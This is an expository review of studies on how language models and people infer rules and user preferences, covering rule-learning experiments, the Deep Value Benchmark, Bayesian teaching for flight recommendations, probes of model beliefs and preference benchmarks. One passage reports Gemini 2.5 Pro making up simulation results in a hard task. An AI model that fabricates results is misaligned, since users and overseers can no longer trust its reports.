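The Brown University study *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025; published in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in 2026) compares language models with the people in an earlier experiment by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman. Participants saw sets of one to five shapes that varied in size, colour and form, and had to work out which ones were "wudsy". They went through 25 sets, about 75 objects in all, and learned the right answers after each set. An average of 22 people worked on each rule. The models read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" instead of seeing pictures.

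Of the 112 rules, 34 depend only on the object itself, such as "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 also depend on the rest of the set, such as "the only blue object" or "the same colour as a triangle". Stating these 78 rules requires quantifiers, the logical equivalents of words like "all" and "some". The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when learners had seen most of the evidence. The Bayesian model in the last row searches through logical rules and favours short ones.

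| Learner | Rules about single objects | Rules about the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma 7B | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| GPT-4, when also asked to state its rule | 93% | 69% |
| Bayesian model | 99% | 88% |

The best language models were about as accurate as people, and both were less accurate on the same kind of rule. GPT-4's score fell in the bottom quarter of human scores on 17% of the rules, about as often as a randomly chosen participant's would.

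The rules that GPT-4 stated agreed with its own labels for 96% of single-rule objects, so they probably reflect whatever produced the labels. Many were long chains of "and" and "or". For "small and blue", GPT-4 gave "small blue (circle or rectangle or triangle)", which is correct but lists every possible shape. For "blue or green", it gave a rule that accepted green objects, blue triangles and blue rectangles, but not blue circles. By the end, it had a rule equivalent to the true one for 44% of the rules about single objects, compared with 82% for the Bayesian model.

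When a rule depended on the whole set of objects, GPT-4 never used a quantifier in its final statement. It described "the unique object that is a blue circle" as "small blue circle", which happened to fit 98% of the examples. For "one of the smallest", it combined sizes and shapes into a rule that fit only 35%. A learner can therefore be right about most objects with a rule that will fail on the next unusual set.

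Loo and colleagues suggest that people, too, may have no strong preference for short rules, and may patch the rule they have whenever a new example doesn't fit. No one can check this against people's own accounts, because participants in the original experiment described their rules much less specifically than they seemed to apply them.

Other work on the same human data, however, gives reason to doubt that people use rules as long as GPT-4's. Lake and colleagues used the same two-step training as for the number game, this time with a Bayesian learner that already favoured short rules. After the second step, which used people's answers, the rules that best described the network had an average of 2.2 fewer logical operations. When the true rule was "the largest blue object in the set", for example, some people accepted a blue object that was not the largest, as if the rule were just "blue".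 This evidence is indirect, since it describes a network fitted to people and not the people themselves.

A rule's length also depends on the language used to write it. "Not a circle" is shorter than "a triangle or a rectangle" only for a learner that has "not" as a basic term, and "grue" is a short word for anyone who grows up with it. Whether a rule is simple therefore depends on the learner's vocabulary, so two learners with different vocabularies can disagree about what the examples mean even if both prefer simple rules.

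### Training a model towards human priors

Loo and colleagues also adjusted about 2% of the weights of Gemma 7B so that its probabilities matched the share of people who called each object "wudsy". On lists of objects it had not seen, the retrained model accounted for 85% of the variation in people's answers, more than the best Bayesian model. Its accuracy rose and dipped at the same points as people's. A model retrained on the correct answers instead was right 93% of the time but accounted for only 58% of the variation in people's answers.

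The effect carried over to some new rules. When the training left out 20 of the rules, the model predicted people's answers to those rules just as well, probably because it had seen their components in other combinations. It barely improved on two rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, a concept that none of the 112 rules contained. It also stayed near chance on "same color as another object", a rule that people learn. Loo and colleagues think the retraining mostly changed the weight the model gave to concepts it already had, which is in effect its prior.

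A better prior isn't always enough to match people's answers. In the number game, Lake and colleagues gave each of the 5,084 hypotheses in their version of Tenenbaum's model its own prior and fitted these priors to people's answers. This raised the model's correlation with people on new sets only from 0.66 to 0.67. Fitting the likelihoods as well raised it to 0.78, still short of the retrained network's 0.81. One reason may be that the Bayesian model drops any rule that an example contradicts, whatever the rule's prior. After 66 and 78, it drops "numbers ending in 6", while the network trained on people's answers still gives that rule some weight.

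### Values or surface features

For an assistant, the important ambiguities arise when two reasons explain a person's choices equally well. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even if the wait is longer. All of these doctors happen to be family doctors. From these choices, a health assistant could learn to recommend any doctor who explains things well, or it could learn to recommend family doctors.

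In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) showed 16 labelled texts to two versions of GPT-3. Two features of the texts predicted the label equally well. For instance, all the texts labelled 1 might be positive film reviews, and all those labelled 0 negative restaurant reviews. The label the model then gives a positive restaurant review shows whether it is using sentiment or topic.

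Both versions strongly preferred the sentiment of a review to its topic, length or final punctuation. On questions about pairs of texts, the version without instruction training tended to follow shallow cues, such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version followed the meaning. With toxic comments, neither had a clear preference. Si and colleagues point out that a user could have intended either feature.

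They also tried to steer the models towards the alternative feature, such as length or punctuation. The instruction-trained version initially followed this feature in 31% of its answers. An instruction that named the feature raised the share from 31% to 55%, while adding examples that fit only that feature raised it from 31% to 52%. A strict Bayesian learner would drop a rule after one example that contradicted it, so either these priors were very strong or the model treated contrary examples as noise.

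The Deep Value Benchmark applies the same design to values. It distinguishes deep values, which are things people want to want when they reflect, such as honesty, from shallow preferences, which are things people simply happen to want. Ashkinaze and colleagues took six of their 11 deep values from the duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice, fidelity and not harming others. The other five, including tradition and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. For the shallow preferences, they had GPT-4o propose pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address, and kept 20 pairs that people rated as shallow, fairly neutral and relevant to many kinds of AI assistant.

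Each item describes a user choosing between two AI assistants for a realistic task in one of eight fields, such as law, finance or healthcare. In one series, the user always picks a legal assistant that avoids causing harm and gives frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and gives updates only when necessary. The test question then swaps the surface features, so that one assistant avoids harm but rarely gives updates, and the other corrects errors and gives frequent updates. The model has to predict which one this user would choose.

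Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models on 400 such combinations of values, features and fields. They showed each model 20 past choices, 40, or a short list of four or five (the paper gives both figures for the short list). Each model answered ten test questions for each combination and list length, or 12,000 in total. The models followed the value in 30% of their answers, and every model was below the 50% expected from a learner with no preference.

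| Model | Standard question | Asked to reason step by step | Told to follow underlying values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

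Larger models did no better than smaller ones. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model followed the value more often, and the average gap across all five was 7 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning, limited to a rationale of about 50 words, lowered the overall rate to 25%. The rationales often mentioned the surface features, and this may have drawn more attention to them. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

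The rate barely changed with the number of past choices, from 31% with the shortest lists to 30% with 20 or 40 choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that more examples did not help, but Bayes' rule gives no reason to expect them to, because a user who always follows the value and a user who always follows the surface feature would make exactly the same choices. Both explanations have the same likelihood after any number of choices, so the test measures the prior.

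The examples could have favoured one reading if the models assumed that people follow one kind of reason more consistently than the other. For instance, if they assumed that people follow surface tastes 95% of the time and values 80% of the time, five perfectly consistent choices would favour the surface reading by 2.4 to 1, and 40 would favour it by about 970 to 1. The flat rate gives no evidence that the models assume such a difference.

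The models' preference also varied with the value. They followed tradition in 51% of answers and universalism in 42%, and followed fidelity and self-improvement least often. They tended to follow values they rated as distinctive and less widely held. Pairs of models gave the same answer to 74% of the questions. They would have agreed on 58% if each had followed the value on a random 30% of questions, chosen independently. So the models seem to share expectations about particular values and features, as well as a general preference for surface features.

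This may be why the Deep Value Benchmark's results differ from those of Si and colleagues, whose models mostly preferred sentiment to punctuation. People sort reviews by sentiment far more often than by punctuation. In the Deep Value Benchmark, the surface features are sensible things to want from an assistant, and the descriptions state them plainly. A model could therefore favour whatever people most often ask for in its training text, which would be the deeper feature in Si and colleagues' test and the surface feature in the Deep Value Benchmark.

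### What people did, and what they didn't do

People checked the benchmark's material in three studies, but none of the participants took the main test. In one study, 28 people rated whether pairs of options differed in deep values or in shallow preferences. Excluding undecided ratings, they agreed with the intended labels 91% of the time for the features kept in the benchmark and 70% of the time across all candidate features. The 91% figure is slightly inflated because the same ratings helped decide which features to keep.

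In another study, 20 people learned that a user ranked one value above another and predicted which of two assistants the user would choose. They picked the one that matched the value in 91% of 200 trials. In the last study, 21 people learned which value and surface feature went with each assistant and had to match the descriptions to the assistants. They were right in 98% of 210 trials. But they could have used the surface features alone, so the 91% is better evidence that people can recognize the values in the text.

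These results show that people can use a value once they know it, but not that they would infer it from a series of choices, which is what the models had to do. When the models were told which value the user preferred, as people were, they predicted the matching choice 95% of the time, slightly more often than people did. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble inferring values rather than applying them.

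The benchmark has not been run on people, so it is not evidence that people generalize from values and models from surface features. People would see the same vague descriptions of values and the same clear mentions of frequent updates, and they might follow the value in 80% of their answers or in 30%. Testing them would be fairly cheap because the shortest lists are enough.

### Is there a right answer?

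Arguably, the models made no mistake. If every choice fits both explanations, the examples don't favor either one, and the benchmark's users are invented, so there is no fact about what they wanted. Ashkinaze and colleagues partly accept this argument. They describe their design as a worst case, write that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that matches the value, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates.

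For some items, the surface reading may even be the better guess. Most people want an assistant that both avoids harm and corrects its mistakes, so it would be odd for someone to rank one above the other in every choice, while always preferring frequent updates to rare ones is ordinary. A learner who knows this would give the surface reading a higher prior.

The usual reply is that this objection applies to every inference from examples, as the grue paradox shows, and people still tend to agree on the answer. Most people would probably assume that the patient cares about good explanations, not family medicine, because they know what patients tend to care about. People can make themselves understood with a few examples because they rely on listeners to share these expectations.

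The Brown study suggests such expectations apply even to artificial tasks. Loo and colleagues think people may have struggled with some rules because they assumed nobody would design a sorting task around a condition like "the same color as all other objects of the same shape". If so, they could have understood the condition and still not looked for it.

Expectations can also outweigh what someone literally says. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues reran on language models, a friend asks Fred whether his new laptop was expensive, and Fred answers that it cost $51. The 66 human participants gave the literal price a probability of about 19% and spread the rest over prices such as $50, $500 and $1,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave $51 a probability of 100% in every run, and GPT-5.2 gave it about 80%. This is an extreme case, like the number-game item with 41, but it shows that recent models can give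 much less weight than people do to common knowledge about laptop prices.

On this view, the right prior for an assistant is the one that matches its users, and researchers can measure it. They could record people's choices when a value and a surface feature favor the same options, then offer the same people options that separate the two. The models in the benchmark would be close to right on average if 70% of people then followed the surface feature. If 70% followed the value instead, an assistant with these models' priors would misread most of its users, and more examples in which the two coincide would not correct it.

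The objection is also weaker when a model is told which kind of reason to follow. For the last column of the table, models were told in the prompt to base their predictions on the user's underlying values whenever these conflicted with shallow preferences. That settles which reading counts as correct, yet the overall rate rose only to 33%. However, the prompt didn't name the value, so the models still had to infer from the choices what the user cared about.

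## Learning a user's preferences over repeated choices

In the Deep Value Benchmark, the value and the surface feature always favoured the same option, so no number of past choices could separate them. Everyday choices usually vary more. Suppose a traveller books a cheap evening flight one week, then pays extra for an evening flight the next week when a cheap morning one is available. The second choice shows that departure time matters more to them than price. To learn from such a series, an assistant needs a likelihood for choices from a short menu instead of the strong-sampling formula.

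### What a choice from a menu reveals

Economists and psychologists often use the softmax choice rule. It gives each option a utility U, a number for how much the user wants it, and makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × utility):

$$P(o_i \mid \text{menu}, U) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,U(o_i))}{\sum_{j}\exp(\beta\,U(o_j))}$$

An option's utility is usually the sum of what its features are worth to the user. β controls how reliably the user picks the best option, from choosing at random when β = 0 to always choosing the best when β is very large. Between two options with utilities of 3 and 2, a user picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 4.

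The randomness need not come from carelessness. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Child as Econometrician* that the same formula results if people always choose what they want most but the observer can't see some of their reasons, such as a traveller's loyalty card, provided the hidden reasons follow a certain bell-like distribution. The formula also contains only the product of β and the strength of the tastes, so a learner who sees only choices can't separate the two, or tell a careful user with mild tastes from a careless user with strong ones.

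Now suppose that a nonstop flight is worth u to the user, and that r<sub>i</sub> is the value of everything else about flight i, such as its price. On a menu where every flight is nonstop, u is part of every utility:

$$\frac{\exp(\beta(u + r_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\beta(u + r_j))} = \frac{\exp(\beta r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta r_j)}$$

The factor exp(βu) cancels, so a user who hates stops and a user who doesn't mind them would choose each flight with the same probability. The choice therefore carries no information about the user's preference for stops, however often it is repeated.

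If a user names three nonstop flights as favourites, and one flight in five on the route is nonstop, then under strong sampling each favourite supports "wants nonstop flights" over "doesn't care about stops" by 5 to 1. The table compares this with choices from menus of three flights that are alike except for stops.

| Where the three nonstop flights came from | Odds after one flight | Odds after three |
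|---|---|---|
| The user named them as favourites | 5 to 1 | 125 to 1 |
| Menus with one nonstop flight, and a user who always picks the best | 3 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| Menus with one nonstop flight, and a user with βu = 2 | 2.4 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| Menus with only nonstop flights | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The number of options limits how much one choice can reveal. An indifferent user picks each of three flights a third of the time, so a single choice can favour a preference over indifference by at most 3 to 1.

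The cancellation holds only if the user has to take one of the flights. If the user could also have stayed home, booking a flight shows that they preferred it to not going, perhaps partly because it was nonstop.

### How people interpret choices

Psychologists use the term inverse decision-making for inferring people's preferences from their choices. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, give the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If no other box has an eggplant sandwich, she probably likes eggplant. If her box is also the only one with a cookie, she may just have wanted the cookie.

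In one study, 85 students ranked 47 cards from the weakest to the strongest evidence that a person liked item X. Each card showed a choice in which the person had picked an option containing X, sometimes along with other items. For about half of the students, the options were bags of candy.

The model applies Bayes' rule to the softmax likelihood with β = 1. In a simplified version, each of three candies is worth 1 to the chooser with probability 0.6, or 2 with probability 0.4. The model then computes the probability that the chooser likes X at least as much as candies A and B.

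| Observed choice | Probability that no other candy beats X |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| A and X, instead of B and X | 0.62 |
| A and X, instead of B | 0.65 |
| X, instead of A | 0.73 |
| X, instead of A or B | 0.77 |

In the second row, both bags contain X, so X can't explain the choice, just as the nonstop flights couldn't. In the third row, the chooser may have wanted A or just two candies.

The model's order for all 47 cards had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the students' average order, where 1 is a perfect match. Using only part of Bayes' rule did much worse. Ranking the cards by how probable the choice would be for someone who likes X best gave a correlation of −0.51, because a choice that anyone would make, such as taking the only bag on offer, scores highly. Ranking them by how surprising the choice was gave 0.74, because this measure counts a surprising choice as evidence for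 X even when X is in every bag. The students departed slightly from the full model by treating a choice with only one option as weaker evidence than a choice with X in every option, although neither reveals anything about X.

The other students saw the same cards, but with electric shocks instead of candies, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X. This changes what many of the choices imply. For example, taking X and A instead of B is unremarkable with candies, but with shocks it suggests that the person hardly minds X or A. These students' order differed substantially from the candy group's, and the model still matched it, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 depending on how its posteriors were converted into an order. The shock group agreed with one another less than the candy group did, and some seem to have used a different criterion.

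In another experiment, Jern and colleagues found that people don't expect others to always pick the best option, which supports a moderate β. These results concern single choices on cards and show only that people rank the evidence sensibly. They don't test whether people can combine a series of choices, which is harder.

Lucas and colleagues applied the same rule to children, some of whom had watched a puppet take five toys of one kind from a box. These children then had two chances to give the puppet a toy, choosing from three kinds each time. They picked the puppet's kind 1.67 times on average when it made up 18% of the box, 1.29 times when it made up half, and 0.96 times when it made up the whole box. The model reproduced this order. It predicts that children learn nothing about the puppet's preference when the box holds only one kind, so they would choose at random and average 0.67.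 The observed 0.96 was not significantly higher, but the model fit better when Lucas and colleagues gave the puppet the option of taking no toy, like the traveller who could have stayed at home.

Preschool children also seem to judge how strong a preference is. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, a puppet chose toy A over toy C all five times and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Although the puppet had chosen B more often than A, 86% of the 31 children concluded that it liked A better. The softmax rule also ranks A higher, because choosing B over C 70% of the time corresponds to a utility difference of about 0.85 at β = 1, and choosing A over C every time suggests a larger one.

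Children have to learn that tastes differ. After an adult showed pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, broccoli made up 12.5% of what 14-month-olds offered the adult, compared with 69% for 18-month-olds. Lucas and colleagues argue that the younger children may be reasoning well from little data. Most people around a small child like similar things, so it takes many observations before differences in taste explain their choices better than some foods being nicer. A language model that assumes every traveller wants the cheapest flight makes the same kind of guess, and will often be right.

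### Five rounds of flight recommendations

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) reports the most detailed test of language models on repeated choices. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which the user chose. After each round, the researchers test it on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the user's choices.

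Each simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features, and a negative weight on price means the user prefers cheaper flights. There are 5<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 624 users, since the one who is indifferent to every feature is left out. Users always choose the flight with the highest utility, as if β were infinitely large.

With only 624 possible users, the Bayesian assistant can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by treating all of them as equally likely, and after each choice it drops every user who would have chosen differently. It then averages the weights of those who remain and recommends the flight that scores best under the averaged weights. If every menu split the remaining users into three equal groups, five choices would leave only two or three of them. Random menus split them less evenly, so even this assistant is right only 81% of the time at the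 end.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. The smaller models learned almost nothing after the first round, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained only 6 percentage points. GPT-4.1 Mini, the newest model in the study, finished at 42%. All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025.

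The human figures come from 720 people, 15 for each of 48 simulated users. These participants improved over the rounds but often fell back on simple rules, such as recommending the cheapest flight. The task is somewhat unfair to them because every set of weights is equally common, so 250 of the 624 simulated users prefer to pay more, and just as many prefer longer flights. An assistant with sensible expectations about travellers therefore starts with the wrong prior. Untrained Gemma reached about 60% on simulated users whose tastes matched those real people had reported. So 47% is a poor estimate of how well people learn one another's preferences, although it does show that five choices weren't enough to correct the participants' expectations.

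Qiu and colleagues tried several ways to improve Gemma's results without changing its weights. Giving it 30 rounds made no difference, nor did asking it to reason step by step or replacing the descriptions with plain numbers. Even when the prompt included the Bayesian assistant's own estimate of the user's preferences, Gemma was right only 38% of the time. Part of its difficulty is therefore in using information about a user. Recommendations calculated from Gemma's ratings of the user's preferences were right 48% of the time, 11 percentage points more than the recommendations it made directly.

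### Why educated guesses teach more than right answers

Fine-tuning worked much better. Qiu and colleagues compared two kinds of training conversation, using the same users, the same menus and ten conversations per user. In one kind, the assistant always recommends the flight that the user goes on to choose. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, it recommends whatever the Bayesian assistant would, including its mistakes. The table gives accuracy after five rounds, including on two tasks not used in training.

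| Model and task | No extra training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, flights | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, flights | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B, hotels | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hotels | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |
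| Llama 3 8B, shopping | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, shopping | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Models learn more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses, even though some are wrong, than from the correct answers, because many correct answers don't follow from anything in the prompt. After one choice, even the Bayesian assistant is right only 58% of the time, so about four in ten of the correct recommendations in the second round depend on facts about the user that the first choice didn't reveal. A model trained to produce them is partly learning noise. The Bayesian assistant's guess depends only on the choices so far and the new menu, so a model can learn to work out the guess from them.

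With unlimited data, the noise should average out and both methods should lead to similar predictions. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they fine-tuned on more examples, so noise may not be the whole explanation.

They also tested two other explanations. The first was that wrong answers help simply by keeping the model from memorizing its training data. To check, they trained Gemma on right answers but replaced 40% of them with random wrong ones, which is about the Bayesian assistant's error rate. Gemma reached only 45%. The second was that Gemma benefited from the Bayesian assistant's prior, which matched the simulated users exactly. When they instead gave the assistant a prior taken from Gemma's expectations, the trained model reached 71%. With a prior that reversed those expectations, it reached 66%, which is still higher than when it was trained on right answers.

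The trained models also became sensitive to how much a menu reveals about the user's preferences. A choice between two flights that differ only in price shows directly whether the user cares about price, while a choice between flights that differ in every respect has several possible explanations. More revealing menus helped both trained versions of Gemma, especially the one trained on Bayesian guesses, but made no difference to the untrained model.

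### Hotels, shopping and real travellers

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with distance, price, rating and amenities as the features. Gains on the hotel task show that the models learned more than facts about flights, but the two tasks are very similar. Shopping is a better test of transfer. The models saw descriptions of real products in 100 categories, and each simulated user had goals such as "machine washable" or "size XL". Nobody could list every hypothesis about what these users wanted, so there is no exact Bayesian assistant to train on.

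Training Gemma only on flights raised its accuracy on shopping from 54% to 73%. Training it directly on shopping conversations raised accuracy to 84%, so the flight training achieved nearly two-thirds of the gain from direct training. But for Qwen, training on Bayesian guesses was only 3 points better than training on right answers. The shopping users also still have fixed goals and consistently choose the product that best fits those goals.

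Real users follow their stated preferences less consistently than simulated users do. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences about flights and then choose from five menus, and only 60% of the choices matched the stated preferences. The Bayesian assistant and the models trained on its guesses both did worse with these people than with simulated users. The untrained models did better with real people than with simulated users, because most people want cheap flights, but they didn't improve as they saw more choices. The models trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses did improve, and they ended up more accurate than the assistant.

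Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models handle noise better than symbolic models do. However, they compare against a Bayesian assistant built on the assumption that users never make mistakes, so a single inconsistent choice permanently rules out the user's true preferences. With a softmax likelihood, the assistant could recover. If the true preferences give four of the choices a probability of 0.8 each and the inconsistent one a probability of 0.1, they are still about 10 times as probable as complete indifference after five rounds. A fairer comparison would use a Bayesian assistant with a moderate β and a prior that matches real travellers.

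The 60% also doesn't mean that people chose carelessly 40% of the time. A single weight on departure time can't represent the preference of someone who wants to leave at ten in the morning, neither earlier nor later. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out that people also act on false beliefs, plan imperfectly and are inconsistent over time. The softmax rule treats all such deviations as random. If a traveller always books late flights in the mistaken belief that they cost less, a softmax learner will infer that the traveller likes flying late.

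### What happens inside the trained model

A model could imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations without keeping track of what the user prefers. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the three versions of Gemma to find out whether the models track these preferences. The researchers define a belief as a probability distribution over the user's weights that is encoded in the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt.

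The version trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. Its mistakes were also more reasonable. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version. But it was too confident, giving its recommended flight an average probability of 74%, while the assistant, using a softmax rule with β = 1, gave its own 46%. The assistant's confidence came closest to the models' when β was set to 4.

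Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained probes, linear formulas that estimate a quantity from the model's activations. They measured how far the belief decoded before the last round was from the Bayesian assistant's belief, where 0 is a perfect match and a uniform guess scores about 0.66. The version trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.25, the version trained on right answers scored 0.40, and the untrained model did about as badly as a uniform guess. The beliefs became readable in layers 15 to 25 of the model's 42.

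A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the encoded belief and checked whether the recommendation followed. They averaged the activations from conversations where the user clearly had a certain preference, such as for short flights, and blended the average into the activations of other conversations. The score combines cases where the recommendation should change with cases where it should not, and a model that never changes its recommendation gets 0.5. The version trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.77, while the version trained on right answers scored 0.52, which suggests that the second version's recommendations hardly depended on the encoded belief. Adding random numbers of the same overall size had almost no effect.

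The researchers also swapped beliefs between the two versions. With beliefs from the version trained on Bayesian guesses, the other version's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The reverse swap lowered the Bayesian-trained version's score from 0.77 to 0.61. If better beliefs were the only difference, the first swap should have raised the other version's score to 0.77, so the two versions must also differ in how they use their beliefs.

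In another test that supports this, Tsvilodub and colleagues used the Bayesian assistant's formula to calculate recommendations from the decoded beliefs. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, agreement with the assistant rose only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using nearly all the information the probes could find. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had encoded useful information about the user but left part of it unused.

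How the model forms its beliefs is less clear. A learner can update after every choice or combine all the choices at the end, and Bayes' rule gives the same answer either way. Blocking the connections needed to combine all the evidence at once forced the model to pass its conclusions from round to round, and agreement fell from 84% to 56%. Blocking the step-by-step route instead lowered it to 68%. This suggests that the model mostly combines the evidence all at once, although neither route alone maintained the original level of agreement.

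Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and positions for the intervention to suit the version trained on Bayesian guesses, so the other version may have scored low partly because these were the wrong places to intervene in it. The results also vary between models. Changing the belief had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen, and Qwen trained on Bayesian guesses gained 7 points when the formula replaced its own recommendation. The claim that such a model is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow holds for Gemma, roughly for Llama, and not for Qwen.

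### Ratings, reasoning and code

The gap between inferring a preference and using it also appears in a film-rating task in BayesBench. Samanta and colleagues gave seven models the average rating that each of four types of viewer gave each film. The models then saw 50 ratings from a new viewer, with the films' titles hidden, and had to identify the viewer's type and predict the viewer's rating for another film. The table shows how far three of the models' probabilities were from the exact Bayesian ones, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100.

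| Model | Distance for the type of viewer | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

The larger models were better at recognizing the viewer and worse at matching the Bayesian prediction for the next rating. Across all seven models, the correlation between the two distances is −0.87. Overconfidence may be part of the reason, since the larger models also often moved too close to certainty when shown flips of a biased coin. Some of the distance also reflects missing information, because the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of each type's ratings while the models were given only averages. An average of 3.5 stars doesn't show whether a type's members all give 3 or 4, or are split between 1 and 5. The paper dates from July 2026, but its models are from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

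*From Prompts to Posteriors* tests newer models, including Google's Gemma 4, and finds that accuracy depends heavily on whether a model reasons before it answers. In one task, a model uses the results of up to six experiments to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. The prompt contains the prior and everything needed to calculate the likelihoods. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the true class was more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian learner. With reasoning, the largest Gemma 4 model tested matched that learner. In a harder version, where the likelihoods have no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method but made up the results. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the exact answer.

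Arithmetic is therefore no longer the main obstacle for reasoning models that can run code. Such a model could list all 624 users in the flight task and eliminate them one by one. It would first have to decide that users score flights by a weighted sum with fixed weights, how common each set of weights is, and how often users choose against their own preferences. The prompt in the protein task includes the equivalent facts, but a traveller choosing flights doesn't provide them. The assistant has to supply the prior and the likelihood itself, and exact arithmetic won't correct a bad guess about either.

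An assistant that learns about someone over months also has to stay consistent between conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* asked three models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% with critics. When each question came in a separate conversation, more than half of the sets of answers broke a basic rule of probability in almost every test. When the questions came in one conversation, this fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4. The paper recommends keeping a record of the model's current probabilities. A travel assistant could keep a short list of what the user seems to want and how sure it is of each item, and the user could read and correct the list.

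## How far a learned preference is carried into new situations

An entry such as "prefers cheap restaurants" on an assistant's list doesn't show when the preference applies. Suppose the three restaurants the user named were all for weekday lunches, and the user now wants a table for a wedding anniversary. The assistant could assume the user wants a cheap restaurant for the anniversary too, or it could apply the preference only to lunches and assume the user wants what people usually want on anniversaries.

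The size principle applies here if each item is a restaurant on a particular kind of occasion. "Cheap at weekday lunches" covers fewer items than "cheap whenever the user eats out". If one in four of the user's restaurant meals is a weekday lunch, three cheap weekday lunches favour the narrower rule by 4<sup>3</sup>, or 64 to 1. An assistant that started at 10 to 1 in favour of the broad rule would still end at 6.4 to 1 in favour of the narrow one.

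This only works if the occasions could have varied. If the assistant runs on an office computer and the user only consults it about lunch, all three examples would have been lunches under either rule, so the odds stay at 10 to 1 for the broad rule. A learner therefore needs assumptions about both what determined the situations and who picked the restaurants.

### Preferences that depend on context

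*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can tell which situation a preference belongs to. The benchmark has 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations between a simulated user and an assistant, followed by a new request. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with Dr. Chen, but to embrace computational methods with Dr. Park. The user only hints at such preferences, by commenting on the assistant's drafts until one fits.

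The tested model has to describe the preference that applies to the new request. GPT-4o then splits this description and the true preference into separate points and compares them. Precision measures how much of the model's description is right, and recall measures how much of the true preference the description includes. The table shows results for five of the ten models, given either the full history or only the conversations in which the preference applied.

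| Model | Precision, full history | Recall, full history | Precision, relevant part | Recall, relevant part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 65% | 70% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 60% | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 52% | 57% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30% | 45% | 58% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 31% | 47% | 60% |

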